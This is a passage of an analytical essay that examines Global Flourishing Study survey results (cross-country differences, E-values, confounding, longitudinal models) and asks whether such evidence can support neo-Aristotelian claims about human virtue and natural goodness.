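Some of these associations appear nearly everywhere, while others depend heavily on the country. In all 21 countries where the researchers asked about it (they didn't in Israel), people who suffered abuse as children have lower scores as adults. The same is true of feeling like an outsider in the family. For most other comparisons the direction is fairly consistent, but the size varies enormously:

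| Comparison | Largest difference | Smallest or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Attends services more than weekly, compared with never | 2.33 in Hong Kong | 0.15 in India |
| Employed, compared with unemployed | 1.50 in the United States | 0.09 in Kenya |
| Married, compared with divorced | 0.92 in Israel | 0.10 in Argentina |
| Weekly services at age 12, compared with never | 1.02 in Poland | −0.22 in Kenya |
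| Good relationship with mother in childhood | 0.63 in Indonesia | −0.14 in Israel |
| Family found it very difficult to get by | −0.92 in Turkey | 0.00 in Sweden |

The four smallest positive or negative differences, in India, Kenya, Argentina and Israel, are all compatible with no difference. One could call the association with attendance universal in the sense that its direction is the same in every country, but a gap of 2.33 is not universal.

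Other patterns reverse in some places. Single people outscore married people by 0.39 in India and by 0.35 in Tanzania. People with more education score lower in Hong Kong and Australia, and scores mostly fall with age in Poland and Tanzania.

Part of this variation may come from the questionnaire. In *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) tested how well individual questions distinguish people who really differ. Many questions with a 0 to 10 scale did this badly in India, Kenya and Tanzania. If people who are doing well and badly give similar answers, differences between groups will look smaller than they are. That may be one reason why the gap for attendance is so small in India and the gap for unemployment is so small in Kenya.

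Hong Kong may have the opposite problem, since people's answers there are so closely correlated that differences between groups look larger.

Crude survey questions can shrink a difference but can't easily reverse it, so there must be another reason why single people score higher than married people in India and Tanzania. Age is a plausible one. Most people who have never married are young, and in Tanzania the young score higher than the old. The comparison of married and single people doesn't adjust for age, so it can't show whether marriage itself is less good for Tanzanians than for Swedes.

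### Could something else explain it?

The childhood regression adjusts for other things, and VanderWeele and colleagues intend it as some evidence about causes. But there may be a *confounder* they didn't measure, something that affects both childhood and adult life. A parent's alcoholism, for example, might make abuse more likely and also harm the child in other ways that last into adulthood.

Researchers cannot adjust for a factor they have no data on, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to account for a result. In 2017, VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding introduced the *E-value*, the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the supposed cause and the outcome, beyond the measured factors, to explain away the result completely.

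The E-value uses risk ratios. If 12% of one group and 10% of another have some bad outcome, the risk ratio is 1.2. For an observed risk ratio *RR* above 1, the formula is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the ratio is below 1, we use 1 divided by it instead. The flourishing score is an average and not a risk, so the researchers first convert the difference between the two groups into an approximate risk ratio. For childhood abuse, the drop of 0.34 points corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.22, and the calculation is:

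E = 1.22 + √(1.22 × 0.22) ≈ 1.22 + 0.52 = 1.74

So alcoholism in the family could account for the whole association if it were 1.74 times as common among people who suffered abuse and also made a low score as an adult 1.74 times as likely. If one of these ratios were higher, the other could be lower. For example, if alcoholism were three times as common among people who suffered abuse, it would only need to make a low score about 1.37 times as likely. An E-value close to 1 means that even a weak confounder could account for the association.

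The confounder would need a strength of 1.74 even after the researchers had adjusted for the family's finances, the child's health and the relationship with each parent. That makes a candidate harder to find, but parental alcoholism or inherited depression seems possible. More likely, such confounders explain part of the association and abuse explains the rest.

The E-value is 1.61 for attending weekly religious services at age 12, 1.46 for a good relationship with one's mother, and 1.25 for having divorced parents. The confidence interval for divorced parents includes zero, so there is little association for unmeasured confounding to explain away.

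E-values address confounding but not biased memory. The "childhood" data come from adults, who answered questions about their past in the same study as questions about their present. People who feel miserable now may remember their parents as colder than they were, and people who are content may forget some of the bad times. Adult well-being would then be influencing the reports of childhood, which is the reverse of the effect being studied.

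VanderWeele and colleagues reply that this bias could completely explain an association only if its effect were at least as strong as the association itself. This defends large differences better than small ones, since a small bias toward happy memories could produce the difference of 0.18 for having had a good relationship with one's mother. The question about religious services at age 12 is less open to this bias because it asks how often people went, not how good the experience was. But children mostly attend services because their parents do, and religious families may differ from others in many ways.

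VanderWeele thinks the association between religious attendance and flourishing is at least partly causal, citing the childhood results and earlier studies. He also points out that Israel, where attendance is relatively high, is one of the few rich countries with high flourishing scores, while Japan has the lowest attendance and the lowest scores. This comparison adds little support, because the two countries differ in many other ways and Japanese habits of answering surveys may account for some of the gap.

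### From one year to the next

Following the same people over time helps with some of these problems. If the researchers record a possible cause in 2023 and the outcome in 2024, they don't have to rely on anyone's memory of 2023. Since 2026, members of the research group have been publishing papers that use wave 1 data to predict wave 2 outcomes.

They use *outcome-wide analysis*, which estimates the association of one factor with many later outcomes in a single study. In a typical study, researchers might test whether optimism predicts less depression. In an outcome-wide study, they would estimate optimism's association with 56 outcomes, including depression, income, smoking and friendship, adjusting for the same other factors each time. Researchers can't quietly drop the outcomes that showed no association, and readers can see which associations are larger than others. The drawback is that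 one set of adjustments can't be ideal for all 56 outcomes.

Padgett and colleagues use sense of mastery to illustrate the method. They compared people who said they "always" or "often" feel very capable in most things they do with those who said "rarely" or "never". They used two models. The lighter model adjusts for 17 facts about people's backgrounds and childhoods, such as age, education and relationship with their mother. The fuller model also adjusts for the other answers people gave in wave 1, including how happy, healthy and lonely they were. The researchers condensed these 79 answers into seven summary scores, which capture about half of the variation.

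The results are in standard deviations, where one standard deviation of the flourishing score is roughly 1.7 points:

| Outcome about a year later | Lighter model | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing score | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Happiness | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Self-rated physical health | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Finding one's activities worthwhile | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Promoting good | 0.13 | 0.04 |
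| Satisfaction with relationships | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Hope | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Loneliness | −0.11 | 0.00 |

People with a sense of mastery score about a third of a point higher a year later in the lighter model, but less than a tenth of a point higher in the fuller model. The associations with hope, meaning and the wish to promote good weaken least, while those with loneliness and relationships almost disappear.

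The lighter model probably overstates the effect of mastery. Happy and healthy people tend to feel capable, and they also tend to be happy and healthy a year later, whether or not feeling capable helps. The fuller model removes this problem but may understate the effect. If feeling capable makes people hopeful, and hope makes their lives go better, then adjusting for hope removes some of mastery's effect. The researchers measured mastery and hope at the same time, so they can't tell which came first.

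The true effect could therefore lie between the two estimates, though this isn't guaranteed. The E-value for the flourishing score is 1.69 in the lighter model. Padgett and colleagues think conscientiousness, which neither model adjusts for directly, could plausibly be a confounder that strong. In the fuller model, the E-value falls to 1.24.

For comparison, they calculated the same kind of ratio for gender, which they had measured. The risk ratio was 1.11 with mastery and 1.20 with the flourishing score, so a confounder only slightly stronger than gender could explain away the associations that remain in the fuller model.

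A single question, however, measures mastery imprecisely, which tends to make associations look weaker. If the measures of mastery and flourishing were only 40% reliable, the true association in the lighter model would be about 0.50 rather than 0.20. Padgett and colleagues regard this as an extreme case. At 70% reliability, it would be 0.29.

Other factors have shown similar results. *Longitudinal associations of dispositional forgivingness with multidimensional well-being*, which uses the same design, found that more forgiving people were doing better a year later on both versions of the flourishing score and on many separate outcomes. But most of the differences were very small, and they generally shrank further in the fuller model. They were larger for psychological well-being than for physical health. Researchers have also used this design to study happiness, in *A longitudinal outcome-wide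 assessment of the impact of happiness on flourishing*, and suffering, in *Suffering and Multidimensional Wellbeing*.

Some of the main patterns from the first wave held up a year later. *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study*, a preprint, compares many possible wave 1 predictors of the wave 2 flourishing score, adjusting for an extensive set of other factors. The most prominent predictors of higher flourishing include marriage, religious attendance, hope, social support, a sense of belonging in one's country, and the freedom to pursue what matters most. Loneliness and pain are among the most prominent predictors of lower flourishing. Doing well in one domain also predicts doing well in the others. The size of these associations again differs considerably between countries.

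A study from New Zealand provides a check on the religious attendance findings from outside the Global Flourishing Study. It uses target trial emulation, which analyzes survey data to resemble, as closely as possible, a randomized trial that nobody could actually run. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* applies this method to a long-running survey, comparing attending at least monthly with not attending for 24 outcomes, from sleep and alcohol use to gratitude and life satisfaction. It supports effects on only some of them. This is a narrower conclusion than the broad advantage in the first wave suggests, although New Zealand isn't one of the 23 places in the Global Flourishing Study, and the size of the association varies a great deal among those places.

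The number of papers can make the evidence look stronger than it is. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study*, count about 70 papers in the collection on the first wave. The papers share the same data and nearly the same code, and the journals relied on one joint review of the methods for each type of analysis. This makes the results easy to compare, but any flaw in the shared method would affect all of them. In 2026 Blanchflower, whose earlier work helped establish the U-shaped pattern of well-being by age, criticized the group's approach to analysis and publication. VanderWeele and colleagues wrote their article partly as a reply.

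The third wave allows a better design, in which researchers take the variables they adjust for from wave 1, the possible cause from wave 2 and the outcomes from wave 3. Hope in 2023 can't be a result of a change in mastery in 2024, so adjusting for it no longer removes part of the effect. The group expects to publish a collection of such papers in January 2027. These papers will have to rely more heavily on predicted answers, because fewer than half of the original participants have answered all three surveys. In Hong Kong, where the gap between people who attend services and people who don't was widest, at most 390 people have done so.

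## Do neo-Aristotelians accept empirical evidence about human good?

Some leading neo-Aristotelians, including Thompson, John Hacker-Wright and Micah Lott, hold that knowledge of what is good in human action doesn't come from empirical science. If they are right, surveys like the Global Flourishing Study can't help to show that justice is a virtue. Others in the tradition, including Hursthouse, think an account of the virtues has to fit what researchers find out about people, and a few psychologists have built research programs on Aristotle. The debate began with evolutionary biology, before there were large surveys of flourishing.

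### The Pollyanna problem

If virtues are traits that humans need in order to live in their characteristic way, it seems natural to consult the scientists who study how humans live. Several critics did, and found unpleasant answers. Moosavi recounts that Elijah Millgram cited research suggesting that people value high rank too much for any kind of justice, and that natural selection has shaped men to rape in certain circumstances. Scott Woodcock pointed to models of cooperation in which groups of altruists keep out free-riders through prejudice against outsiders. If such traits belong to human life as night vision belongs to the owl's, then xenophobia is a virtue. Neo-Aristotelians seem to assume, without evidence, that human nature will turn out to be nice. Millgram called this the Pollyanna problem, after the relentlessly cheerful heroine of a 1913 children's novel.

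Some of the science is doubtful, and scholars in several fields have attacked the work on rape in particular. Moosavi still thinks disputing the studies one by one is a poor defense. Nobody arrived at their view of justice by reading evolutionary psychology, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if better research supported that view.

Foot could leave the nasty traits out of her description of human life, but she would need a reason for doing so. Woodcock (2006), in *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel*, argues that she must either accept clearly objectionable conclusions or rely on a separate ethical standard to rule them out, and that standard would then take over the role her theory gives to human nature.

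Andreou (2006), in *Getting On in a Varied World*, makes a subtler case that doesn't depend on humans being nasty by nature. She imagines a flying insect, the bleeker, that grows up far-sighted or near-sighted depending on cues early in life. The species needs this flexibility, so neither sort of bleeker is defective. Similarly, one real species of moth hatches two broods a year. The spring caterpillars eat oak flowers and come to look like them, while the summer caterpillars eat leaves and come to look like twigs. What a caterpillar eats in its first three days determines which form it takes. Andreou asks why just and unjust people couldn't be like the two sorts of caterpillar, each suited to the conditions in which they grew up.

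A single individual can also behave inconsistently and still be sound. A mother bird may drive off a predator and then do nothing while an older chick kills the youngest, and a bird that tries to rear every egg doesn't necessarily raise the most chicks. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, on whom Andreou relies, thinks that probably no mammal species has mothers who commit to their young regardless of circumstances. Hrdy explains the killing of newborn girls in some human societies as an extreme case of this conditional commitment. People are certainly inconsistent in smaller ways too. In one experiment that Andreou cites, 87.5% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. The experiment was small, but few readers will need it to believe that the same person can be kind and callous on the same day.

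Foot can say that inconsistency is common and still a defect, as missing teeth are. Andreou answers that someone has to show it is a defect. She shows only that Foot hasn't ruled out a function for injustice in human life, although she thinks mixed characters are the reasonable default.

Her argument assumes that function means serving survival and reproduction. Foot used that test for plants and animals, but she didn't think it was enough for humans. So a neo-Aristotelian can accept that infanticide sometimes helps a family reproduce and still deny that it belongs to living well as a human being. But neo-Aristotelians then need a different test for people, to replace the simple one that worked so well for the peacock's tail.

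Andreou makes a good point about lions. Whether a lioness that neglects her cubs is defective depends on how lionesses treat their cubs when the cubs are weak or food is scarce, and we can learn that only by watching lions. Foot took it as obvious that such a lioness is defective.

### Knowledge from within

The usual neo-Aristotelian reply is that evolutionary research is the wrong place to look for human goodness. Thompson gives the most general version, attacking what he calls the empiricist propositions, one of which is that all substantive knowledge of a life form comes from observation. A man who gets up from the kitchen table to put his camera away upstairs knows what he is doing without observing himself, just as he knows that he is hungry. Hunger, thought and intentional action use powers that belong to the individual's life form, much as doing long division requires having learned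 some method of calculation. They can't arise as a peculiarity of one individual, as a scar can. So the man can learn by reflecting on himself, without observing any other human, that humans get hungry, think and act on purpose.

If this is right, the empiricist proposition is false. But showing that humans act on purpose falls well short of showing that justice is a virtue, and Thompson claims only to have made room for knowledge of the virtues from within. He also concedes that the special knowledge of doctors and dentists is purely empirical, and that his Martian observer would learn the same facts that humans know from within.

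If the same held for the virtues, an outsider could collect evidence about them. Thompson says that we can judge which practical thoughts are characteristic of humans only by using our own judgments about what makes sense and what counts as a reason. He gives an observer's evidence no part in how humans come to know the virtues, though he doesn't argue that it would be worthless.

Hacker-Wright takes a similar line. According to Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, he thinks that humans know their own life form partly through a kind of self-interpretation that falls outside science. Lott supplies the fullest argument, in *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* (2012). With Moosavi's account of it filling in the steps, it runs roughly as follows:

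1. What is naturally good in a living thing depends on the characteristic way in which its life form pursues its ends.
2. Humans characteristically pursue their ends by practical reason.
3. So anyone who wants to know what is naturally good in human action has to know what it is to reason well about what to do.
4. Reasoning well about what to do includes recognizing what justifies an action and what doesn't.
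5. Empirical science doesn't tell anyone what justifies an action.
6. So empirical science can't tell anyone what is naturally good in human action.

If psychologists proved that people crave rank, as in Millgram's example, Lott could accept the finding and still ask whether the craving gives anyone a good reason to trample on others. No experiment will settle that question. On his view, the practically wise person can settle it, using knowledge that resembles the know-how of someone skilled in a craft. Unlike an oak, which lives its life without any idea of what oaks are, a virtuous human acts on an understanding of human good.

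Premise 5 is plausible if it means that no study shows, by itself, that an action is justified. Lott's conclusion then holds in the same limited sense. Science can't have the last word on the virtues, but it may still supply evidence about them. A father deciding how strict to be has good reason not to crush his daughter's confidence, and he doesn't need a psychologist to tell him so. But he can easily be wrong about whether strictness does crush it, and researchers can study that. The comparison with crafts supports the same point. A carpenter knows things that a materials scientist doesn't, but still changes glue when tests show that the old one fails in the damp.

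Elsewhere, Lott accepts a role for observation. *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon* (Woodcock 2018) quotes a paper in which he and Daniel Groll, using the bobcat as their example, insist that learning about life forms "requires actual fieldwork!"

People may also disagree about who counts as practically wise. Callicles, who thought that conventional justice stunts people, would choose someone quite different from Lott's candidate. Moosavi notes that Lott starts by assuming that some people are virtuous, so his argument wouldn't convince a moral skeptic, though she adds that Millgram and the other critics aren't skeptics.

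The strict position has a further problem. Woodcock describes how neo-Aristotelians deal with awkward specimens. An emu with unusually small wings is defective if we think of emus as birds that fly, but if we describe the emu as a flightless bird, its small wings are a sensible saving of resources. On his reading, Foot's defenders hold that we partly create these standards and can revise them as we learn more, so no odd specimen can refute them. Woodcock also cites Richard Kim's warning that a theory cut off from ground-level observation is open to the wishful thinking that worried Millgram.

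If a finding that unjust people live very well would not count against the natural goodness of justice, then a finding that just people live well can't count in its favor. So a neo-Aristotelian who answers Millgram by declaring empirical results irrelevant can't consistently cite the Harvard surveys when the results support their view.

### Moosavi's dilemma

Moosavi thinks that Lott's reply saves one half of the neo-Aristotelian position by giving up the other. Foot and Hursthouse both call their view naturalism, which means that they take moral goodness to be part of the natural world. Moosavi sets out their argument like this:

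1. *Naturalness.* Norms of natural goodness are natural.
2. *Normative adequacy.* Norms of moral goodness are norms of natural goodness in human beings.
3. So norms of moral goodness are natural.

It is easy to defend the claim that natural goodness is natural, or the claim that it matches morality, but harder to defend both together. If natural goodness means whatever evolution favored, it is natural but may include xenophobia. If it means whatever a practically wise person approves of, it will match morality, but it isn't clear what makes it natural. Lott explains how we could know what is good in human life. Moosavi objects that this doesn't answer the critics, who were asking whether what we know is a fact about the natural world.

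She suggests resolving the difficulty by arguing from other living things. If plants and animals have natural goodness as a matter of plain fact, and human goodness is the same kind of thing, then human goodness is natural too, even if we need practical reason to know what it consists in. The argument then depends on whether plants and animals do have natural goodness. Male elephant seals fight each other over females and are sometimes injured or killed. William Fitzpatrick argues from such cases that the real function of an animal's traits is to spread its genes, whether or not the animal is better off for it. Neo-Aristotelians reply that by function they mean the part a trait plays in the characteristic life of the species. They then need to show that functions of this kind exist.

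Thompson argues that we can't recognize a thing as an organism, with parts such as wings and activities such as eating, unless we already have some idea of its life form. For example, the same process of cell division is reproduction in an amoeba and growth in a human. Moosavi replies that this may show only how people ordinarily think, and scientists have overturned ordinary thinking before, such as most people's intuition that a moving object needs something to keep it moving.

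Lott and Hacker-Wright add that biologists study living things and must therefore rely on the idea of a life form too. Moosavi answers with the history of organic chemistry. It began as the study of substances from living things, which chemists believed to contain a vital force. Chemists later found they could obtain the same substances from non-living sources, and organic chemistry became the study of carbon compounds and no longer relied on the distinction between living and non-living.

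Moosavi wants neo-Aristotelians to make their case within biology, and she thinks they may well succeed. Critics have attacked the gene-centered picture on which Fitzpatrick relied, and some biologists and philosophers, including Denis Walsh, now treat whole organisms as the main agents of evolution. Even if they are right, someone would still have to show that their idea of an organism is the same as Thompson's. In a related project, Eckert (2025) argues that Aristotelian ethics needs a consistent philosophy of nature to count as naturalistic, and that this was Foot's ambition in *Natural Goodness*.

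This is a real concession to science, but it gives surveys little role as evidence. In Moosavi's view, biology bears on whether oaks and bobcats have a good of their own, but we still need practical reason to determine which human traits are virtues. If biologists found no use for the idea of a life form, the analogy between virtues and roots would fail, but justice would be as good as before. Surveys could at most help fill in the details of natural-historical judgments, a role Moosavi grants to scientific findings in her later paper.

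### Four ends and six domains

Hursthouse leaves more room for evidence than Thompson or Lott does. She asks whether a trait serves the four ends of social animals. Andreou quotes a passage in which Hursthouse imagines that good human beings are those who seize whatever they want, unconstrained by law or morality. She argues that such people wouldn't bother about their children, who would presumably all die of neglect. Her argument depends on a prediction, so a critic could challenge it with facts about how selfish people actually bring up children.

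Andreou reports that Hursthouse admits her position is in trouble if it doesn't fit the empirical facts. Her position is more vulnerable to empirical evidence than Foot's because Hursthouse, unlike Foot, thinks that human nature is harmonious, meaning that being good and living happily go together.

Even so, Hursthouse agrees that we bring values with us when we describe human life. *Virtue and Prejudice* (Birondo 2016) explains this approach with the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. Evidence can show the sailors that a plank is rotten, but they can't rebuild the whole ship from nothing in dry dock.

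Her four ends look at first like a short version of VanderWeele's list of domains. Side by side, they match badly:

| Hursthouse's end | Closest domain | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Health | People rate their own health, and anyone who dies leaves the survey |
| Reproduction | None | None of the twelve questions is about having or raising children |
| Characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain | Happiness | Any source of happiness counts, and none of the twelve questions is about pain |
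| Good functioning of the group | Relationships | People say how content they are with their own relationships, not how well their group works |
| None | Meaning | The nearest thing is practical reason, which for Hursthouse is how humans pursue the four ends and not a fifth end |
| None | Character | Character is what Hursthouse uses the four ends to assess |
| None | Financial security | Money is a means to the ends |

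Hursthouse's tests and flourishing scores differ most over children. She doesn't think everyone ought to have them, but a way of life in which hardly anyone did would fail one of her tests, even though the people could be cheerful and have an excellent average flourishing score. The score also can't show whether a group functions well, since someone may be entirely content with their friends in a country that is falling apart.

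Hursthouse separates character traits from the ends by which she judges them, so finding that honesty serves those ends is informative. VanderWeele counts character as part of flourishing, so anyone testing Hursthouse's claims with his questionnaire would first have to remove the two character questions from the score. They would still have no data on reproduction.

### Aristotle among the psychologists

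Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory perhaps suits a neo-Aristotelian better than the flourishing score does. They hold that people in every culture have three basic psychological needs. *Autonomy* is acting from motives one endorses, *competence* is being able to do things well, and *relatedness* is having close ties with others. People whose needs go unmet do worse, much as an oak does worse in shallow soil.

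With the philosopher Randall Curren, Ryan and Deci have joined this theory to Aristotle's ethics. On their account, people live well by choosing for themselves to pursue things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship and personal growth. People who live this way usually feel well because it satisfies the three needs, which pursuing wealth or fame for its own sake mostly doesn't. Because this account separates living well from feeling well, researchers can test whether the first leads to the second. They can also test whether the needs are universal, which is close to testing a natural-historical judgment about what humans require.

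It's less clear that the theory leads to the virtues. A mafia boss who freely chose his trade, excels at it and adores his family may satisfy all three needs. The philosopher Lorraine Besser-Jones, who builds an account of virtue on the same needs, argues that people can't properly satisfy them without treating others with care and respect. That is partly an empirical claim, and the mafia boss is a hard case for it because he may be able to meet his need for relatedness by being kind to only a dozen people.

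The psychologist Blaine Fowers draws on the same evolutionary science that the critics used against Foot. He argues that humans evolved to depend on close bonds and cooperation, and that virtues are the strengths they need to pursue the goods of such a life. This gives scientific grounds for counting cooperation as part of human nature. But in Woodcock's models of human cooperation, prejudice against outsiders helped to sustain it. Fowers therefore needs evidence about what human sociality includes and also some judgment about which parts of it are worth cultivating.

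Kristján Kristjánsson, a philosopher of education, wants Aristotelians to work with social scientists but complains that the scientists are too reluctant to take positions on values. Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman, who compiled a catalog of character strengths, described their claims about virtue as "descriptive of what is ubiquitous" and not normative. Kristjánsson, in *A Tale of two approaches*, finds this position ambivalent, and quotes the philosopher Valerie Tiberius, who thinks it avoids the problem. The position also makes the catalog less useful to neo-Aristotelians than it may appear, because a list of what people everywhere admire would be evidence about human opinion, while a natural history of humans has to be about human life.

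In 2024, Xavier Symons and VanderWeele, of the Harvard group, compared Aristotle's account of flourishing with the theories of well-being that philosophers usually debate today, which identify a good life with pleasure, with getting what one wants or with a list of objective goods. Aristotle's account differs from all of these because, as Birondo points out, it defines flourishing as rational activity in accordance with virtue over a complete life. Neither a state of mind nor a good character amounts to flourishing, because a person could have either and do nothing. This matters for surveys because most of VanderWeele's twelve questions are about how people feel or how their lives are going. The statement "I always act to promote good" comes closest to what Aristotle meant by flourishing.

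### What surveys avoid, and the price

Studying people today isn't enough to free flourishing surveys from the Pollyanna problem. The researchers who run them aren't interested in which traits spread human genes in the Stone Age, but neither were Foot and Thompson. As Andreou explains, Foot and Thompson care about a trait's function now, whatever evolution selected it for. But Andreou thought that killing newborn girls might still serve its old function in some places.

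The choice of outcomes keeps infanticide out of the survey results. Researchers ask people whether they are happy, healthy and content with their friends, but don't count their descendants, so a trait that gives people many grandchildren and a miserable life will look bad. This deals with the part of the Pollyanna problem that comes from judging a good life by reproductive success, a standard neo-Aristotelians never accepted for humans.

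Domination and xenophobia are harder to exclude. People at the top of a hierarchy may well be more satisfied than those below them. A sense of belonging in one's country predicts a higher flourishing score, and people can get that sense from a generous community or from one that bonds over its dislike of foreigners. If researchers found that the second kind of community produced higher scores, few neo-Aristotelians would add xenophobia to the virtues. They would say that the questionnaire had missed something. They might be right, but they would be using a prior view of the virtues to decide which results to believe. Woodcock makes the same charge against Foot, using evolutionary psychology instead of surveys.

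Using surveys also weakens the reply to Fitzpatrick. Moosavi defends Foot by arguing that flourishing means living the characteristic life of one's kind, which needn't fit our intuitions about welfare. The elephant seal's bloody fights may be part of flourishing as an elephant seal. By the same reasoning, whether a person is content or miserable needn't show whether they are flourishing as a human being. A neo-Aristotelian can still treat reported happiness as a fallible sign of flourishing.

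The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that what matters for well-being differs between cultures, so no universal list of virtues could follow from facts about well-being. Birondo replies that Prinz treats well-being as a subjective state, so his version of Aristotelianism leaves out Aristotle's own idea of flourishing. This is a good defense of Aristotle, but people who rely on questionnaires can't easily use it, because their evidence consists mostly of reports on subjective states. They have to address the variation that Prinz describes, such as the gap between people who do and don't attend religious services, which is far wider in Hong Kong than in India.

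Birondo doesn't think that differences of this kind make agreement hopeless. He develops an example from Prinz in which farmers share their resources and value trust, while herders in dangerous hills are quicker to use violence to defend their flocks. The farmers can think their own way of life better without forcing it on anybody, and in Birondo's view each community should be ready to listen to the other's reasons as well as give its own. A survey could add to that conversation, and might well show that the trusting herders are worse off than the suspicious ones. But it would describe the herders' lives as they are now, and couldn't show whether they would all live better if they made the hills safe enough for trust.

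## Can survey results support natural-historical judgments?

Even if Hursthouse is right that evidence can count for or against an account of human good, a survey gives us percentages and averages, not natural-historical judgments like "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles". In the Global Flourishing Study, for instance, 37% of participants said they never attend religious services. To get from that figure to "humans worship together", we have to move from a percentage to a general truth about humans, then from an association to a cause, and then from a cause to a purpose. Researchers can help a great deal with the first two steps, but the third also requires a judgment about what is good in a human life.

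### From 37% to "humans do"

Of the other participants, 20% attended services a few times a year, 10% one to three times a month and 32% at least weekly. Numbers like these can't settle whether "humans worship together" belongs in the natural history of humans. Even if 95% attended every week, the sentence might be like "humans catch colds", which is true of nearly everybody but doesn't make a person who never catches one defective. And it might belong there even if only 5% attended, just as "the umbrella jelly's egg grows into a medusa" belongs in the natural history of the jelly though nearly all the eggs die.

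Frequency does matter in a weaker way. Moosavi adapts an example from Lott in which a hunter doesn't shoot a tiger because its facial fur reminds him of his mother. The fur saves the tiger's life, but it isn't naturally good, because tigers don't generally have fur like that and it doesn't generally protect the ones that do. A natural good must be both common and generally helpful, and a large survey is a good way to look for both. Worship is common enough, since about six in ten participants attend at least a few times a year, but it's harder to say whether it generally helps.

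Variation between countries can count against a judgment, but not all variation does. Attendance is lowest in Japan, and this refutes nothing by itself, just as a reef full of stunted cross jellies wouldn't change what a cross jelly is. It would be more damaging if people in some countries lacked a supposed need and lived just as well without it. The researchers' method of combining countries gives some idea of how often that happens. Padgett and colleagues assume that the true difference in country *i*, θᵢ, comes from a normal distribution:

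θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the average difference across countries and τ measures how much the countries really differ, apart from the noise in each one's estimate. If the assumption holds, about 95% of countries lie within 1.96τ of μ. For four of the childhood results from the first wave, that works out as follows, in points on the 0 to 10 flourishing score:

| Childhood factor | μ | τ | Range for about 95% of countries |
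|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or sexual abuse | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.54 to −0.14 |
| Feeling like an outsider in the family | −0.26 | 0.14 | −0.53 to 0.01 |
| Good relationship with mother | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.40 |
| Weekly services at age 12 | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.12 to 0.66 |

The ranges are rough because they ignore the uncertainty in μ and τ, but only the range for abuse lies entirely on one side of zero. "Children who suffer abuse do worse as adults" therefore looks like a general truth about humans, at least in countries like these. "Children who attend services do better as adults" probably has exceptions, which may include Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania. All three have slightly negative estimates, though none is clearly different from zero.

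A reversal in one country need not refute the judgment that children need health. In Germany, VanderWeele and colleagues found that adults who recalled poor health in childhood scored 0.40 points higher than those who recalled good health, and the confidence interval excluded zero. With this many countries and comparisons, a few odd results will turn up by chance, and we have plenty of other reasons to think that children need health. But a neo-Aristotelian who explains away every reversal like this has made the judgment immune to evidence. A reversal should count against the judgment if it persists in later waves and neither the questionnaire nor some local hardship accounts for it.

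Weakening a judgment to fit the survey results can also leave it too weak to identify defects. If many people live well without religion, perhaps humans just gather regularly for some purpose or other. Moosavi considers the same move for Slijper's goat, which was born without forelimbs and which she calls Hopper. If we replaced "goats have four legs" with "goats have at least two legs", Hopper would have no defect, but neither would an ordinary goat that had lost two legs and could barely stand. "Humans gather for some purpose or other" has the same problem, since it covers a choir and a lynch mob equally well.

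### From association to cause

If humans worship together in order to live well, then living well must depend on worship in some way, not just occur alongside it.

The E-values for the childhood results are mostly below 2, so fairly ordinary confounders could explain them. The second wave helps, but Padgett and colleagues state that two waves can't control for confounding well enough to give causal estimates, because they can't separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. Someone who attended services in 2023 and was happy in 2024 may have been cheerful and sociable all along. With more waves, researchers can test whether a person's life goes better in the years after they start attending.

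VanderWeele and colleagues also cite earlier longitudinal studies, experiments and quasi-experiments, which suggest that marriage, work and religious attendance each have a causal role. Nobody can randomly assign children to cold parents, so evidence about parental affection has to come from observation and from natural experiments such as adoption.

Even a sound causal estimate from a survey may not support a judgment about what humans need, because surveys compare people who live in the same society. They can show what somebody gains by attending services when many of their neighbors don't, or by keeping promises when most other people keep theirs. But the argument that humans need justice was about a shared way of life. A cheat surrounded by honest people may do very well, but that wouldn't show that people could raise children and carry out joint projects if everyone cheated. Similarly,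 attending services might help people in Hong Kong partly because a close-knit minority looks after its own members, in which case the benefit could shrink if everybody joined.

Comparing whole societies would be more relevant, but the study covers only 23 places, which differ in wealth, language, politics and much else. So the evidence is strongest for traits that benefit a person whatever others do, such as good health, and weakest for traits like justice, whose benefits depend on many people having them.

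### From cause to purpose

Even if researchers establish both a general truth and a cause, that isn't enough to support a natural-historical judgment, and Moosavi uses volcanoes to explain why. Volcanoes form when magma from the earth's upper mantle comes to the surface, and they erupt when pressure builds up. Both claims are true generics. Geologists even describe a life cycle in which a volcano forms, becomes active, erupts and goes extinct, and the earlier stages help to cause the later ones. Yet a volcano that never erupts isn't defective, and it would be misleading to say that volcanoes form in order to erupt.

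"The S has F in order to have G" is true only if F helps to cause G and both are good in the life of S. If purpose were merely causation between typical features, volcanoes would have a natural history by which we could judge them. According to Moosavi, they have none because nothing in a volcano's cycle is good for it or in its "life".

A result from the Global Flourishing Study shows why a good outcome isn't enough to support a natural-historical judgment. Adults who suffered abuse as children volunteer and help strangers more often than other adults. Suppose the abuse causes this, perhaps by making people more alert to suffering. Helping strangers is good, but nobody would say that humans abuse children in order to produce helpful adults.

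Abuse also fails the test that the sheep's short wool failed, because no good feature of human life exists for the sake of abusing children.

This revives the circularity objection, but Moosavi thinks the conditions are still informative. If we assume only that survival is good for a tiger, we can work out that speed is a natural good in tigers and that the lucky fur isn't. We have to assume a few goods at the start, but we can then use observation to identify others.

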